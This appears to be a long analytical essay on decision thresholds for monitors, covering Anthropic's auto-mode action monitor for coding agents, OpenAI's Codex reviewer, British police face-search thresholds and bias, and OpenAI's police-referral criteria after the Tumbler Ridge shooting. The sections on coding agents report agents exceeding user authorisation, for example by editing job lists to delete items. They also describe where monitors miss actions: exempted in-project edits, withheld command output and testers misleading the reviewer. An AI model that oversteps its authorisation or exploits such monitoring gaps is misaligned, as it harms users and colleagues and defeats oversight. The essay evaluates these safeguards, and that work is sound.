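Whether the slow stage is worth having depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Without it, the monitor would catch about ten more of every 100 overreaching actions and block about eight more of every 100 harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, removing the slow stage would be worthwhile only if a miss were as bad as about 780 false alarms. Deleting a production database is surely worse than 780 retries, but needlessly renaming a file is not. False alarms this common would also do more harm than forcing retries. A session would reach the limit of 20 blocks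 after about 235 harmless reviewed actions, instead of about 5,000, and the user would then have to approve actions manually again.

Moving the threshold also does little to reduce the most common kind of miss. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, if a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change, the monitor might treat this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

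### Auto mode against paid testers

Anthropic compared the monitor with human approval in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment, and in each session the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. They blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%.

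| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester allowed | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. Testers also got worse during a session. They blocked about 17% of commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Baggage-screening research describes a similar decline.

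The gap is far too large to be chance, but the experiment has important limits. The testers had no project to protect, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work. The commands were clearly dangerous, which probably favours a monitor with a written list of dangerous actions. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for either side, so we can't tell how much of auto mode's lead comes from better judgement and how much from a lower threshold. The earlier 0.4% suggests that auto mode wasn't blocking indiscriminately, but that figure came from different actions and an earlier version.

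Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users choose the mode. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to production systems by hand, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm.

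A test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, is more informative about unfamiliar attacks. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work and showed Anthropic some of those that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. On attacks Apollo had held back, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, but these may have resembled the ones it had seen, since the same team devised both.

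On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, unless the user had already chosen another mode. Current versions start in auto mode on every plan for interactive work in a terminal or the editor VS Code, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's settings for health data. The evidence supports this choice for people who would otherwise approve every request without reading it or switch the checks off. It doesn't show that auto mode is better than a careful reviewer, and Anthropic said in March that for someone who reads each request, the change is "arguably a regression".

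### A stress test with unclear permissions

Anthropic warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that the monitor might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous. To test this, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and clearing out stored files. A typical request was to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" in an environment that also contained other people's similar jobs. For each request, a fixed rule determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

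The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode missed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions (19.8%).

Part of the explanation is that the monitor never reviewed 93 of the actions, because they were edits to files inside the project folder. In this test, those files included lists of the jobs, services and stored objects. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list directly. Exempting such edits from review is reasonable for source code, because somebody can inspect and undo them later, but not for a file that controls a running system. The monitor still doesn't review edits inside the project folder, except those to certain protected files.

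The exemption doesn't account for most of the gap, however. Among the 160 actions that the monitor did review, it blocked 29.7% of the unauthorised ones and 31.9% of the authorised ones. Across the four tasks, its decisions therefore gave no useful information about whether an action was authorised, and no threshold could have fixed that. Results for single tasks were better. For job cancellations, counting unreviewed edits, auto mode stopped 47% of unauthorised actions and 11% of authorised ones.

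The likely reason is that Anthropic withholds the results of commands from the monitor. These include the list of jobs, which the monitor would need to determine whether a job belongs to the user. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never named a particular job, the monitor can't determine whether the agent looked it up or invented it. This resembles the case in which Qian's detector receives a simplified view that hides the difference between safe and fatal inputs.

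The monitor was stricter on high-impact systems than on low-impact ones. False alarms rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while misses fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. The cost formula recommends lowering the threshold when a miss would do more damage, but doing so here mostly blocked legitimate work.

These figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which was measured on 52 cases from everyday work that were noticeable enough for somebody to object to them. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and many of the forbidden actions would look routine to anyone without the list. To predict a miss rate, an operator needs to know which kind of case is more common in their own work. Most programmers probably face a mix closer to Anthropic's, while a team that runs shared clusters may face many cases like the stress test's.

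The study also used one agent model, ran each request once and relied on a second model to judge the actions. A person checked 50 of the judgements and agreed with 44, and reversing the other six would barely change the result. Anthropic has since given the monitor more information about the state of the repository, which may help in cases involving branches but will probably help less in those involving other people's jobs.

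### Blocking in advance or reviewing afterwards

OpenAI released a similar monitor for Codex in April 2026, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. Codex works inside a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. A separate AI agent reviews only the actions that would leave the sandbox. In a typical 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 need review. The reviewer rejects seven, and Codex finds a safer alternative for four of those, so a person has to step in for the other three.

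The reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached, but that figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's because the cases are different. It also approved 99.1% of real requests, but subtracting that from 100% doesn't give an exact false alarm rate, because OpenAI used requests that users had approved, and people with approval fatigue will have approved some that they should have refused. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands.

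A monitor that blocks actions before they run usually judges them one at a time, but a series of individually acceptable actions can add up to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI found this with a model built for long tasks. It paused internal use of the model, then rebuilt its safeguards to include monitoring of the whole sequence of actions. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra, this monitoring covered all internal use of Astra and similar models, including the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

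OpenAI has reviewed its internal coding agents in this way since at least GPT-5.4. A monitor reads the record of what an agent saw, thought and did, and people look at the more serious cases within about 30 minutes. That is too late to prevent an agent from deleting a database or leaking a password. But the review can reveal that an agent has been working around its restrictions, so that engineers can stop it or retrain the model.

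The two approaches call for different thresholds. Each false alarm from auto mode interrupts the agent, so Anthropic needs a low false alarm rate and accepts more misses. A false alarm in a later review only takes up a reviewer's time, so the threshold can be lower as long as there are enough reviewers. A later review can also use evidence that doesn't exist when the agent proposes an action, such as what the agent does next. A company with the resources for both should block actions it couldn't undo and review the rest afterwards.

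The harm from errors won't stay the same for long with either kind of monitor, because the agents change. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did. More frequent overreach justifies a lower threshold, even if the monitor works as well as before.

### Who sets the threshold

Anthropic makes most of the choices. It writes the instructions for both stages and the built-in block list, and it made auto mode the default. The limits of three blocks in a row and 20 in a session are fixed for everyone.

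An administrator can list the places that a company trusts, add rules or turn auto mode off. But users can add exceptions, and these can override the administrator's ordinary blocking rules. An administrator who wants a firm prohibition has to put it in a separate list that Claude Code checks before it consults the monitor. OpenAI's internal system also has administrator rules that users can't override.

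The monitor ignores such rules if they come from settings files stored in the project itself. Otherwise, anyone who could add a file to the project could loosen the monitor.

The user can lift many blocks by naming the exact action. Permission to force-push, for example, must name the branch. The user can also tell the agent not to do something, and the monitor will enforce that. But the monitor finds this instruction by rereading the conversation each time, so the instruction may be lost when Claude Code shortens the record of a long session.

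Several customers have used these controls to set different thresholds for different work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, and an engineer at Gusto who checks each action by hand when working on production systems. Gusto also found that about 10% of its sessions contained a block, which it took as evidence that the monitor was useful. But that figure doesn't separate correct blocks from false alarms. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

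Every false alarm disrupts the user's work, while the harm from a miss often falls on colleagues whose computing jobs are deleted or customers whose data leaks. Users therefore have a reason to loosen the monitor more than their employer would want. The administrator is better placed to decide which places the agent may trust and which actions it may never take. Users should still be free to make the monitor stricter or to approve a single named action.

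Administrators can't make that decision well without error rates for their own kind of work. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from its own employees' sessions, and a company that rewrites the rules is no longer using the monitor Anthropic measured. Before allowing an agent onto a shared cluster, an administrator could give it a few dozen ambiguous requests in a copy of the system and count the actions the monitor fails to block, as Ji and colleagues did for about $16.

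## Police face searches in Britain: a threshold raised to reduce bias, then lowered

By September 2024, Britain's police chiefs had a laboratory's test results comparing their face search software's errors by sex, age and ethnicity. They raised the threshold in response and kept the higher setting for about a month. They had more information than a company that lets a coding agent onto a shared cluster, which usually has no error rates for that kind of work.

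### Searching for someone who may not be there

Police forces use the Police National Database to identify people from pictures after a crime. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, often from CCTV, a doorbell camera or social media. The software compares it with about 19 million photographs of people detained at police stations and scores each one for similarity. It lists the photographs that score above a threshold, with the closest match first. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month.

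If the person in the picture has never been arrested, the database holds no photograph of them. Some photograph will still be the closest match, so without a threshold the software would return a lookalike for everyone who isn't in the database. The software's hit rate is the share of searches for people in the database that return the right photograph. Its false match rate is the share of searches for people not in the database that return any photograph.

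The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives both rates for the database's software, made by Cognitec. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and searched for them among about 180,000 police photographs. With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches for people who were in the database. The software therefore needs a threshold mainly to reject people who are not in it. At a threshold of 0.70, 32.6% of searches for such people still returned somebody. At 0.80 the figure was 2.7%. At 0.90 it was zero, but the hit rate had fallen to 91.9%.

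### Error rates by group

Those averages hide large differences:

| Group | False matches at 0.85 | False matches at 0.80 | False matches at 0.70 | Hits at 0.80 | Hits at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.0% | 3.0% | 48.0% | 99.2% | 96.9% |
| Asian men | 0.4% | 5.3% | 38.6% | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 71.6% | 99.4% | 90.1% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 26.8% | 98.9% | 83.0% |
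| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 14.9% | 98.6% | 92.1% |
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.4% | 98.8% | 90.5% |

Age mattered too. At 0.80, the false match rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

At 0.80, the false match rate for Black women was almost 100 times that for white women. This ratio is very imprecise because the white women's rate is based on roughly one false match, but the difference between the rates is far too large to be due to chance. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, but the difference grew from 10 percentage points to 57, so lowering the threshold can look fairer by the ratio and less fair by the difference. At 0.90, nobody was falsely matched, but the hit rates diverged, to 98% for Asian volunteers, 91% for white volunteers and 87% for Black volunteers.

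A false match affects the person whose old police photograph comes up, not the stranger in the CCTV picture, though the two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people in the pictures searched had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as those arrested. Black women make up about 1% of arrests, but at a threshold of 0.70 they were 9% of the top false matches. Asian men were 7% of arrests and 27% of the top false matches.

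None of these rates can be applied directly to the real database, which is about 100 times larger than the one in the test and so contains more potential lookalikes. In the laboratory's 2023 test of a different program, Computer Weekly reported, the false match rate rose from one in 60,000 with a list of 1,000 faces to one in 6,000 with a list of 10,000. If false matches also grow in proportion to the number of photographs here, a rate of 0.2% on the test database would become about 19% on 19 million photographs. The real database also has a different mix of people, and CCTV stills are often much worse than the volunteers' photographs. The laboratory warns that image quality can shift the scores enough to require a different threshold.

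### The order and its reversal

*UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, draws on internal documents to reconstruct how the police responded to the results. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and then ordered a threshold high enough to reduce it significantly. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the order was withdrawn by the following month.

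The forces had a serious argument for lowering the threshold. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, counts about 253,000 retrospective face searches in 2024. At that rate, the higher threshold would have left almost 9,000 more searches a month with no result, and some of those would have been for violent offenders whose photographs were in the database. The council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced bias by race, age and sex, but says it made "a once effective tactic" much less useful. The Home Office adds that a match is intelligence, not evidence. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must compare the faces and look for other evidence before acting.

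Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the London police's use of face recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. The deputy commissioner of the ICO, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator about the bias until the week before publication in December 2025, despite regular meetings.

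Neither side's argument shows how many of the lost leads pointed to the right person. Suppose the higher threshold was 0.90 and police pictures scored like the laboratory's. The software would then have found 92% of the people who were in the database. Only 14% of searches returned a possible match at that threshold, so at most about 15% can have been for people in the database. Of the 56 searches in every 100 that originally returned a possible match, at least 41 would then have produced only lookalikes, and the forces would have lost very little. But a blurred still of the right person probably scores lower than a sharp photograph, so the higher threshold may have removed many correct matches too. The forces could have checked by following up a few hundred of the lost leads before reversing the order.

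Human review also offers limited protection, because a lookalike that the software has picked from 19 million faces will often look very like the suspect to a person as well. By November 2025, according to the council's documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, though nobody knows how many people officers had questioned by mistake. In January 2026, police arrested an Asian man after a retrospective face search wrongly matched him with another man of South Asian heritage. Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, report that officers suspected him of a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited.

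The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold, but the Home Office said that, at the threshold police use, the test found over 99% of people who were in the database. The hit rate was 97.4% at 0.85 and 99.0% at 0.80, so the current threshold is evidently below 0.85 and probably no higher than about 0.80. False match rates differ most between groups in that range.

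### Why one threshold gives unequal error rates

A single threshold can produce different error rates for different groups, because their scores can have different distributions. In a hypothetical example, true matches in two groups centre on a score of 4, measured in standard deviations. The best lookalike for an absent person centres on 0 in the first group and on 1 in the second, perhaps because the software was trained on fewer faces like those in the second group. A threshold of 2.33 finds 95% of the people present in each group, but it also returns a lookalike for 1% of absent people in the first group and 9% in the second.

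A threshold of 3.33 for the second group would lower its false match rate to 1%, but its hit rate would fall to 75%. Separate thresholds can equalise one kind of error, but they make the other unequal. Only a program that tells the second group's faces apart as accurately as the first group's can equalise both.

On the laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 raises the hit rate for Black women by 1.4 percentage points and their false match rate by 8.7 points. If half of the people searched for are in the database, that adds about six false leads for each extra correct match. For white women, it adds about one false lead for every 18 extra correct matches. Using one threshold for everyone therefore means a very different trade-off between correct matches and false leads for different groups.

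Separate thresholds would be awkward to apply. Someone would have to judge an unknown person's ethnicity, sex and age from a poor picture, and a wrong guess would apply the wrong threshold. The laboratory's three ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 24 combinations, with about 16 volunteers in each, which is too few to set a threshold for any of them. People of mixed heritage have no published rate of their own. A rule that openly treats suspects differently by race would probably be unlawful in Britain, even if it were meant to reduce bias.

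A simpler remedy is to set the threshold at 0.85 for everyone. On the test data, this kept every group's false match rate at or below 1.2%, and the overall hit rate was only 1.6 percentage points lower than at 0.80. The forces' experience suggests that the hit rate would fall more on real pictures, but it doesn't show how much more.

Better software could make the threshold easier to choose. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec had improved its algorithms since the version the police were using. The Home Office has instead bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), every true match scored at least 3,981 (on Idemia's own scale) and every lookalike scored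 below 3,052. Any threshold between those two scores gave no errors for any group.

Outside that band the rates diverged again. At a threshold of 2,010, the false match rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, although the differences between ethnic groups were not statistically significant. The band may also be narrower in use. Even with no false matches in 3,914 searches, the true rate could be nearly 0.1%, which would become about 8% with 19 million photographs. So the police will still have to choose a threshold, and they should first test it on the real database with real CCTV stills. In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin using the new software in 2026, but it now says forces can have it from 2027.

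### Live cameras and published thresholds

Live face recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted or missing people, and officers nearby decide whether to stop anyone it flags. The forces that use it are much more open about their thresholds. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* lists thresholds of 0.64 for the Metropolitan Police in London and for South Wales Police, and 55 out of 100, or 0.55, for Essex Police. Essex uses a different company's software, and each program has its own scale, so the lower number does not necessarily mean that Essex is more lenient.

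ID Tech reported that the 2023 test of London's software produced no false matches at a threshold of 0.64 and one at 0.62. At 0.58 and below, the software falsely matched Black people significantly more often than others. London and South Wales therefore use thresholds at which the measured bias disappears, as the police chiefs briefly tried to do with the national database. One reason live systems are treated differently from the database may be that someone officers wrongly stop in the street knows about it and can complain or sue, while a person who wrongly appears in search results may never find out.

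The police can still change these thresholds. The Court of Appeal noted in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*, its 2020 judgment on live recognition, that the manufacturer generally suggests a threshold and that most systems let the user change it. South Wales allows a lower one only if the application gives "a full rationale". In London, a police director named Chiswick suggested that an emergency such as an ongoing terrorist attack might justify a lower threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Met police director says live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation*. This follows from the cost formula, since a miss would then be far worse than usual, but officers are also most likely to be armed and in a hurry during such an emergency.

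In Essex an authorising officer, usually a superintendent or someone more senior, decides the threshold, and the force records it for each deployment (Essex Police, 2026). *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026) explains the choice of 0.55 and reports 350 positive alerts and four false ones among nearly 2.6 million faces. Jennings wrote the assessment and is also the authorising officer, so the person responsible for the threshold also judged whether it was fair.

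Three of Essex's four false alerts had little to do with the threshold setting. Two came from tiny, low-quality pictures on the watchlist. Another came from a side view of a missing child, which the software matched to a passer-by with a score of 75, far above any threshold the force was considering. These were unfamiliar inputs, and Essex responded partly by setting the software to reject faces below a minimum size. That would stop the tiny pictures, but not a clear photograph taken from the side.

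Two studies of the Essex software at 0.55 also produced different results. The National Physical Laboratory measured a hit rate of 89% and found no significant differences between groups. Cambridge researchers had 188 actors walk past police vans in Chelmsford. The cameras recognised only about half of those on the watchlist, and recognised Black actors significantly more often than others. False matches were rare, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, compared with a quarter of the sample. Essex paused its deployments in August 2025 and resumed them in April 2026, after changes to the software and its procedures, with the threshold still at 0.55.

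### Whether experts should choose the threshold

Essex also asked the police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, whether it could lower the threshold to 0.51. Taylor replied that the 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms. These percentages can't be compared directly, because the 1.7% is a share of the few wanted people who walk past, while the 0.23% appears to be a share of everyone else. If one passer-by in 5,000 is on the watchlist, the lower threshold would add three or four identifications and about 2,300 false alarms per million faces. Essex would probably see fewer false alarms than that, because its watchlists are much shorter than the longest in the test. Even with accurate figures, someone has to decide how many innocent people officers may stop for each wanted person they find.

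The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot avoid decisions of this kind. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. The worse a mistake would be, the stronger the evidence must be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug is free of a lethal ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

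Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do. Jeffrey pointed out that people may use the same finding for different purposes. A given probability that a vaccine is safe might be high enough for treating animals but too low for treating children, so no single standard of acceptance could be right for both. Rudner had already objected to part of this reply, arguing that settling on a probability means accepting the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

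Much of the database case fits Jeffrey's account. The National Physical Laboratory published error rates at a range of thresholds, in effect several points on the ROC curve, and let the police choose among them. That was sensible, because a laboratory has no special authority to decide how many false leads the police should accept in a burglary or murder investigation. Jeffrey's point about multiple uses also applies. A weak match may justify an hour of an officer's time in a murder inquiry but not in a shoplifting case, so a single national threshold is bound to be wrong for some investigations.

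The software reports similarity scores rather than probabilities. A score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance that two pictures show the same person. Converting a score to a probability would require knowing what share of suspects are in the database and how scores are distributed for that quality of picture and that kind of face, and nobody has measured these for CCTV stills. Even with probabilities, an officer could not weigh 19 million of them, so somebody has to cut the list off before the officer sees it.

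Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), which shows that such judgements arise well before the final conclusion. In studies of whether dioxin causes cancer, for example, pathologists had to classify ambiguous slides of rat liver, and how they resolved the doubt affected which kind of error was more likely. The police tests involve similar choices. The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the differences between groups are not statistically significant. At 0.85 the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, a gap that the laboratory considered too small to assess for significance with 401 volunteers. Under that rule, a small study is more likely than a large one to find a system equitable. The convention is defensible, but it puts the burden of proof on the people who may be harmed.

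Rudner and Douglas are therefore right that values enter both the threshold and the evidence for it. Jeffrey's division of labour is still the better guide to who should decide, provided the experts publish their conventions along with their error rates. In this case the experts did report to somebody else, but the decision fell to police forces, which gain from every extra lead. The people whose photographs might wrongly come up had no say and didn't know there was a choice.

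### What the law requires

Britain has no act of Parliament specifically about police face recognition. The rules come from common law, data protection and equality law, and police guidance, none of which sets a threshold. The Bridges judgment established that a public body's duty to consider equality requires a police force to take reasonable steps to find out whether its software is biased. A private company choosing its own threshold has no such duty. Because the duty is to consider equality rather than achieve it, a force could argue that it had complied by weighing the bias against lost leads.

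The government opened a consultation on new legislation on 4 December 2025, the day it published the laboratory's findings, and closed it on 12 February 2026. It responded on 4 November. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) promises a statutory framework and a single independent oversight body with powers to enforce standards. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that the technology must be independently tested for bias and that the new body could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. A legal code of practice will set standards for every force.

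These plans would address some of what went wrong in 2024, since a regulator with inspection powers could have asked for the test results. They do not yet specify who would choose a threshold or who could lower it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) welcomes the proposals but asks who will determine whether each use is acceptable, and how national technical standards will emerge. The Police Reform Bill may settle these questions, but the government had not introduced it when the commissioner wrote on 17 November. A requirement to test for bias would achieve little by itself, since forces went back to the lower threshold even after the police had the database software tested and the test found bias.

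The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which doesn't bind British police, is more specific about procedure. It classes systems that identify people remotely by their faces as high-risk, whether they work live or on stored images. Their makers must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state it in the instructions. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this rule for policing where two checks would be disproportionate. Police generally also need approval from a court or an independent authority to search recorded images, except when they are first trying to identify a suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act bans most live use by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

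The ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act sets no numerical threshold either, which is reasonable because every program has its own scale. Its rule on double-checking resembles existing British practice and has the same weakness, since two people shown the same convincing lookalike may well make the same mistake. A legal limit on the false match rate for each group would constrain the threshold more directly, and would require the police to measure that rate on the real database.

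## Reporting chatbot users to police: OpenAI's threshold before and after Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI decides whether to tell the police about people who discuss violence with its chatbot, ChatGPT. These decisions, like face searches, can send officers to someone's home, but OpenAI has published no error rates for them. British police chiefs had a laboratory's error rates when they changed their face search threshold. In June 2025 OpenAI decided not to report a user who had discussed violence with ChatGPT, and on 10 February 2026 that person attacked the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The attack killed eight people, five of them children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27 others, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

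### Three decisions about one account

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers. They had to judge whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. According to O'Leary, OpenAI closed the account for breaking the rules but did not refer it to the police because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". Victims' families, who sued OpenAI in April, say the company had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI told the RCMP, Canada's national police force, about the account only after the shooting, as Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after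 Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* reports.

The account therefore crossed the thresholds for a flag and a ban, but not for a referral. As with the sentries, it makes sense for the most drastic response to need the strongest evidence. A more sensitive detector would have made no difference in June 2025, since the existing one had already flagged the account.

Detection failed later, when the user opened a second account and OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who return did not catch it. The company found the account only after the shooter's name became public. When a company bans a user without a referral to police, the user learns that somebody is watching and the company loses its view of the conversations, while nobody outside the company learns there was cause for concern.

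Who decided not to refer the case to police is disputed. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Sharma, 2026) summarises the province's allegation that reviewers identified a credible risk and recommended telling the RCMP, but that the company's leaders declined. No court has tested this allegation. If it is true, the written criteria mattered less than the leaders' judgement of how much evidence was enough, and better criteria alone would not have changed the outcome.

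### From evidence of a plan to evidence of risk

Before the shooting, OpenAI had described its rule only briefly. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, reviewers could report a user to the police if they judged the user an imminent threat to others. O'Leary's letter explains how the company loosened the criteria but doesn't give the old ones in full.

| | June 2025 | Criteria in the February 2026 letter |
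|---|---|---|
| What justifies a referral | Credible and imminent planning | Credible and imminent risk |
| Target, means and timing of the violence | Apparently expected in the conversation | Not required |
| Help with difficult cases | None mentioned | Mental health and behavioural experts |
| Result for this account | Ban | Ban and referral |

The last row is based on O'Leary's statement that OpenAI would refer the account if the company discovered it today. That is a little hard to reconcile with the word "imminent", which appears in both versions, because the attack came about eight months after the ban. Either the reviewers saw signs of a more immediate threat, or "imminent" now covers a much longer period than it normally does.

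Sixteen days after the shooting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts "several months ago". The looser rule may well have been in force while the June case was still in OpenAI's records. If so, applying it to recent bans might have brought the case up again. Any organisation that lowers a threshold could recheck the cases that fell just short of the old one.

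### 120 dangerous users among 1.2 billion

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose, hypothetically, that one user in 10 million is planning a serious attack, and that the automated system flags all of them along with one harmless user in 100,000. It would flag 120 dangerous people and about 12,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the flags would be correct, even though that false alarm rate would be extraordinarily good for a monitor that reads conversations. This is the same calculation Axelsson made for network intrusions, applied to people instead of log records.

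The share of flags that are correct depends on what counts as dangerous. If the company also wants to find people planning less serious assaults, there might be 1,200 of them, and 9% of flags would be correct. But the average correct flag would then prevent less harm.

Reviewers have to find the 120 dangerous users among the 12,000 flagged. They would naturally look for the usual features of a plan, such as a target, a weapon and a date. Suppose each of these three appears in the chats of 60% of the dangerous users and 10% of the harmless ones, independently of the others.

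| Features required for a referral | Dangerous users reported (of 120) | Harmless users reported | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 26 | 12 | 68% |
| At least two | 78 | 336 | 19% |
| At least one | 112 | 3,252 | 3% |

The strictest rule misses 94 of the 120 dangerous users, but it looks excellent to anybody who checks only its reports, because two-thirds of those reports are right. Each feature is fairly common among dangerous users, but the rule requires all three, so it misses anyone who leaves one out, such as the date of an attack, which people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot.

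A missing feature is evidence, but the strict rule treats it as decisive. In this example, the evidence is modest: a chat without a date is less than half as likely to come from a dangerous user as from a harmless one. A flagged user who has mentioned a target and a weapon but no date would still have about a one in seven chance of being dangerous, yet the rule would drop the case. The Patriot battery made a similar mistake in the opposite direction in 2003, when it gave too much weight to a missing radio reply as a sign of an enemy.

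Real features won't be independent, since someone who names a target is probably more likely to also name a date. That would make the strict rule less bad than it looks here. But it would still do worst on unfamiliar cases, because people write such checklists from attacks whose planning they already know about.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes a further stage between review and referral. Cases that show signs of serious real-world harm go to a more in-depth investigation, which uses "structured criteria" to assess the overall risk. This is a sensible use of deferral, as the extra context may separate dangerous users from harmless ones better than any count of features. But if the criteria again give most weight to the parts of a typical plan, untypical plans will be missed at this stage rather than earlier.

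### What a wrong decision costs

A missed attacker can kill people, and the hypothetical figures support lowering the threshold for reporting somewhat. Requiring two features instead of three catches another 52 dangerous users and reports another 324 harmless ones. If police stopped one in five of the attackers reported to them, the change would prevent about ten attacks, with roughly 31 harmless people reported for each. Most people would probably accept that. Requiring only one feature would prevent about seven more attacks, with about 420 harmless people reported for each, which is a much harder choice. It would also give police more than 3,000 reports to work through, so they might take longer to reach the correct ones.

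A wrong report can do far more harm than an uncomfortable police visit. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, describes a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's justice ministry. The man spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The referral may have saved a child's life or put an innocent man in jail, but either way investigators needed the whole conversation to judge what he meant.

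Users lose some privacy before anyone contacts the police. In the example, staff read the private conversations of 12,000 harmless people to find 120 dangerous ones, whatever the threshold for referral.

The cost formula also leaves out how users respond. People tell chatbots about violent thoughts that frighten them, and some may stop if they believe the company could call the police. The chatbot could then no longer steer them towards help, and the company would be less able to notice if they became more dangerous. Others would move to a service that watches less closely. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for chatbots, but the worry is old. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, the 1976 case on which British Columbia relies, a dissenting judge warned that requiring therapists to warn potential victims would deter patients from seeking treatment.

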